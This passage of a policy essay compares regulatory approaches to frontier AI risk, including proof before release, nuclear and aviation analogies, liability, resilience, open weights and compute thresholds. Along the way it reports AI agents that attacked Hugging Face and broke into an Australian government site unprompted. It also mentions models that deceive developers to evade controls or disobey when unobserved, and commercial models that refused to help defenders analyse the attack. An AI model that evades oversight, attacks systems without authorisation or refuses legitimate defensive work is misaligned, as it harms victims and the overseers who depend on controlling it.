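In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject probability estimates like Amodei's because, they say, forecasters have no set of similar past events and no precise model to work from. They call a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might settle the question. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements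 resolved the uncertainty.

This is a good objection to the numbers, but if we don't know whether the risk is zero, we can't assume it is negligible. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that no incident the leading developers have disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, but a few years without such an incident are weak evidence about how large a loss could be.

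### Learning from accidents

Trial and error is affordable only if each error is affordable. Suppose an industry needs 20 serious accidents to learn how to prevent most such accidents. Those 20 would cost $2 billion in total if each cost $100 million, but $2 trillion if each cost $100 billion.

People can also learn from failures that do little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. In their example, someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot ignores traffic laws, its owner will shut it down and redesign it long before giving it a more dangerous task.

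The July attack on Hugging Face partly supports the view that small failures can be useful lessons, since it did little known damage and led OpenAI to improve its monitoring. But the attack began in a test, where failure should have been safe, and OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Small failures are useful lessons only if they stay small and the people in charge pay attention.

### Who would pay

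Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that costs $500 billion. The expected loss to society is $500 million a year. The company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that to prevent the accident, even if spending ten times as much would benefit society.

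For smaller failures, companies may pay more than the harm they cause. The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing about nine times the estimated direct cost of the two crashes. OpenAI has probably spent far more responding to the Hugging Face attack than the attack cost Hugging Face.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that accidents from careless use of AI will do most of their harm locally, which gives each country a reason to regulate its own industry. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race and provoked a strong backlash in many countries. They leave cyberattacks on other countries out of this argument because they count those as misuse. The Medicare breach doesn't fit this division well, because an American company's agent broke into an Australian government website without anyone ordering the attack.

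Developers don't receive all the benefits of their models either. If a rule delays a model that would have helped doctors, patients bear much of the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can reliably measure such losses, which makes it hard to show that a strict rule does more good than harm.

### Proof before release

Even if a failure would be costly and developers would not pay for all of it, requiring them to prove a model is safe before release works only if regulators can judge the evidence. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026), a self-described sceptic of new regulation asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough. Narayanan and Kapoor think such rules suit AI poorly because the risks are so hard to identify before people start using a model.

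A rule that applies only at release may also come too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly running an unreleased research model, so such a rule would not have prevented the attack. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. An advance rule would therefore have to cover testing and internal use as well.

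The argument is reasonably strong for models with dangerous knowledge or access, but it doesn't show what kind of rule would work. Most proposals draw on rules for older technologies.

### Nuclear-style control

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One frequent example is the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to the United Nations after the Second World War. It would have given an international body control of the raw materials for bombs and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it thought the plan would preserve American dominance. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty did better because by then the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

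Several of the proposals would treat advanced computer chips like enriched uranium, as a scarce material that governments can track. The best argument for this approach is that it limits the hazard directly. If only a few organisations can build the most dangerous models, governments can watch those organisations closely without having to understand how the models work.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. The main techniques are well known, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They expect governments to need ever stricter measures to keep control, such as licences for each release and a ban on publishing models. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software in a similar way but eventually gave up, and encryption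 became the basis of online banking.

Chips are easier to track than software, but even chip controls have gaps. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the US Commerce Department has only just addressed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

A delay of a few months can still be useful. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities. The benefit depends on whether hospitals, power companies and others use that time to fix their systems.

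### Aviation-style certification and reporting

Aviation has the most impressive safety record of the technologies people compare with AI. Kierans and colleagues describe how developers of aircraft software must document it throughout its life so that authorities can audit it. They argue that this requirement has helped innovation by clarifying who is liable for what.

Aircraft certification would be harder to copy for AI than it looks on paper. If Downer is right, regulators can predict that a new airliner will be reliable because it closely resembles earlier ones with long service records. Like airliners, frontier models run in many copies, but developers replace them within months, and a new model may behave quite differently from the last.

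Incident reporting is easier to transfer to AI because it doesn't require anyone to predict reliability. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (2025), developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The definition would exclude many near misses, because most of it requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in known damage, so whether it counts seems to depend on how a court would read that exception.

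California also keeps the individual reports confidential, but from January 2027 it will publish an anonymised summary each year. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and may keep attackers from learning about unfixed flaws, but it makes the reports less useful to other developers. The operators at Three Mile Island had not heard about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, and a short anonymous summary might not have given them enough detail.

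A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not make companies discover breaches sooner. The Medicare breach happened in June, and OpenAI's security team had recorded it only by 12 August. Under a 15-day rule, the Australian government would have learned of the breach about two weeks earlier than it did from OpenAI's email, but still more than two months after the breach happened.

### Affirmative safety

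Wasil and colleagues use the term "affirmative safety" for requiring developers to prove that their activities are safe enough. Regulators would list the main risks and set a limit for each. As illustrations, they suggest one in 100,000 for a major threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and one in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They take the idea partly from nuclear regulation, under which the designers of a US reactor must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

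Developers could offer evidence about a model's answers, internal workings and training, and about their own security and emergency plans. In one proposed test, a developer examines two models that give identical answers, one that always follows instructions and one that disobeys when it infers that nobody is paying attention. The developer must tell them apart using only their internal workings, then do the same with a larger group of models.

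The approach has the advantage that ignorance about a model's risks counts against the developer. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who said of the Challenger disaster that earlier flights without a catastrophe did not guarantee the next would be safe unless engineers completely understood the danger. If a regulator instead has to prove that a model is dangerous, the developer can release it when evidence is lacking.

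However, nobody yet knows how to produce the proof. To show with 95 percent confidence that something happens less than once in 100,000 trials, a developer would need to run about 300,000 realistic, independent trials without it happening. Reactor engineers avoid this by combining the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but an AI model has no parts with known failure rates. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

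A regulator who strictly enforced a limit on the probability of a catastrophe might have to ban every frontier model. If the regulator accepted weak evidence instead, it would be approving models based on numbers that nobody could check, which is Downer's complaint about reactors. Regulators would be more honest if they required specific tests and precautions without claiming to know that probability.

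Limiting each developer's risk also doesn't limit the total risk. If ten developers each have a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is about one in 10,000.

American proposals differ in who would have to prove what. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal would require high-risk systems to pass tests in isolated government facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

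Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden on the government. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to stop a model. It could do so only if it could foresee the model soon causing a disaster that killed or badly hurt more than 50 people or did more than $1 billion in damage. That would protect developers from arbitrary bans, but the government would need strong evidence about a kind of event that has never happened.

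### Liability and the Price-Anderson Act

Liability requires less foresight from regulators, because developers decide which precautions to take and pay damages if they choose badly. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had no radio receiver, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. They argue that courts could use voluntary AI safety standards in the same way, as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do.

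A court can't collect $500 billion from a company worth $50 billion, however. Compulsory insurance would help, because the developer would pay premiums to cover some of the harm it could not afford to compensate. But insurers would have trouble setting the premiums, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate an average loss.

The nuclear industry had a similar problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps US operators' liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues say this helps victims get compensation quickly, though it leaves a gap between what they can receive and what an accident could cost.

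The cap also weakens the operator's reason to prevent the largest accidents. If the cap is $15 billion and an accident does $150 billion of damage to other people, victims or taxpayers bear 90 percent of the cost. A precaution that reduced the damage to $50 billion would save the public $100 billion but would not reduce the operator's liability.

Kierans and colleagues nevertheless see the Act as a model for AI. Developers would accept strict safety and documentation standards in return for limited liability. This could be a good bargain if the standards are demanding and inspectors enforce them. Otherwise it would recreate the problem liability is meant to solve.

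It may also be hard to decide who caused the harm. Nuclear operators who fail to secure their plants remain liable for what third parties do, and Kierans and colleagues want a similar rule for AI developers. That seems fair if thieves steal a poorly protected model. It is harder to justify if a fraudster asks a model for a persuasive email, because the developer may be unable to distinguish the request from ordinary marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that such uncertainty could discourage useful work.

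### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For email fraud, they would rely on spam filters, safer browsers and staff training instead of trying to stop models from writing emails. Against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. They also want schools, hospitals and power grids to have AI tools for finding their own security flaws.

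The industrial cases support this approach to severity. BP could have saved lives at Texas City by moving the office trailers, whatever caused the tower to overflow. Better protection around the pier might have saved the Baltimore bridge, regardless of why the ship lost power. Such measures also work against misuse. For example, a spam filter can block a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it.

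They also argue that a model often lacks the context to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so its safeguards may stop defenders too. This happened to Hugging Face when commercial models refused to help it analyse the July attack.

Critics doubt that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for the comparison to hold. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were replying, argues that extraordinary government action is justified because even developers don't know what new capabilities their models will have. *AI is not normal technology* makes a related objection, that a technology's effects can be gradual at first and still differ from those of earlier technologies.

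Resilience also gives AI developers no extra reason to be careful. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience does not impose costs on AI companies, but this means a hospital may have to pay for defences against risks that a developer created. A tax on developers could pay for the defences, though it would reward the more careful ones only if it depended on their safety records.

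Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have neglected resilience, partly because it requires many agencies and organisations to cooperate. Resilience also has limits when the harm is very large or spreads by itself. Spare hospital beds help in an epidemic, but preventing the release of the virus would be far better.

Resilience and advance rules are partly compatible. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protections whether or not AI turns out to be extremely dangerous. These measures are also the easiest parts of the other proposals to defend.

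### Open model weights

The two approaches conflict most over open weights. A model's weights are its trained parameters, and if a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy.

The main argument against publishing a model is that nobody can recall it afterwards. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, and Waymo can update its whole fleet. The developer of an open model cannot withdraw or update copies on other people's computers, and users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards.

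The main argument in favour is that a wider choice of models reduces dependence on any one of them. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use one model that has a 1 percent chance each year of a disabling fault, which would affect all of them at once. If the hospitals are instead divided equally among ten independent models with the same reliability, the chance of at least one fault a year rises to almost 10 percent, but each fault affects only 100 hospitals. The expected number of affected hospitals is ten a year in both cases. Using several models makes failures more frequent but less severe, which is better if patients can go to a neighbouring hospital.

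Variety and openness are different things, however. Ten closed models from ten companies would give the same protection, while 1,000 open models adapted from one original might all share its flaws. Variety also does little against misuse, because an attacker needs only one model that will help.

Open weights also let researchers study models freely, and Hugging Face could investigate the July attack because it could run a model on its own computers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend supporting open models cautiously and being ready to change course if AI becomes more dangerous. But a government that changes course can stop only future releases. A sensible compromise for the most capable models would be to give defenders access some months before publishing the weights.

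### What the law assumes

Lawmakers already assume that larger models can do more harm. Under the EU AI Act, which Kierans and colleagues quote, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact. California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

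New York and Illinois have passed laws on similar matters, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Tam's *United States* gives the dates of these laws. President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement in September, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
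| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026; safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027; transparency, safety plans and incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar subjects; annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary; internal controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee |

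The White House accord does not name a common auditor or a single way of testing models. The White House has since told developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. They also describe three serious bills in Congress that would each create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. None has become law. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

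SB 53 also defines severity. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping control.

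The words "single incident" leave unclear whether harms from a shared fault should be counted together. Suppose agents running the same model break into 200 companies over several months and do $10 million of damage to each. The total is $2 billion, which meets the law's threshold if the break-ins count as one incident but not if they count as 200. The 737 MAX crashes raised the same question. For technologies with many identical copies, it makes more sense to add up the harm from a shared fault.

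### What compute measures

A count of training operations, or "compute", is not a good measure of complexity. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, or fragment of text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs:

6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 10^25 operations

Training a model with a tenth as many parameters on ten times as much text takes the same amount of compute. A model's training compute therefore isn't enough to determine even how many parameters it has, let alone how well people understand it.

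Compute is a better guide to capability, since larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. But developers keep finding more efficient methods. If the compute needed for the same result halved each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 6 × 10^24 in four years, which is below both thresholds. The new model could do just as much harm. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that smaller models may also pose a catastrophic risk in future.

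A compute figure also leaves out much of what determines the harm. It is the same whether a developer runs one agent or 1,200, and whether the agents have no internet access or have the passwords to a power grid. In the Hugging Face attack, two models of roughly similar scale accounted for very different shares of the activity.

Compute thresholds are practical because developers can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, while they may not discover its capabilities until afterwards. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year and to prefer ones that are simple, predictable and open to outside checks. The EU's broader list of criteria includes a model's autonomy and its number of business users, which are closer to the causes of severe harm but harder to measure in advance.

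Regulators could use compute to decide which developers must test their models, then base stricter duties on what each model can do, which systems it can access and how many copies will run. They would also need a way to cover smaller models with dangerous capabilities. A developer that gave a small model control of a chemical plant should face stricter rules than one that used a huge model to summarise documents.
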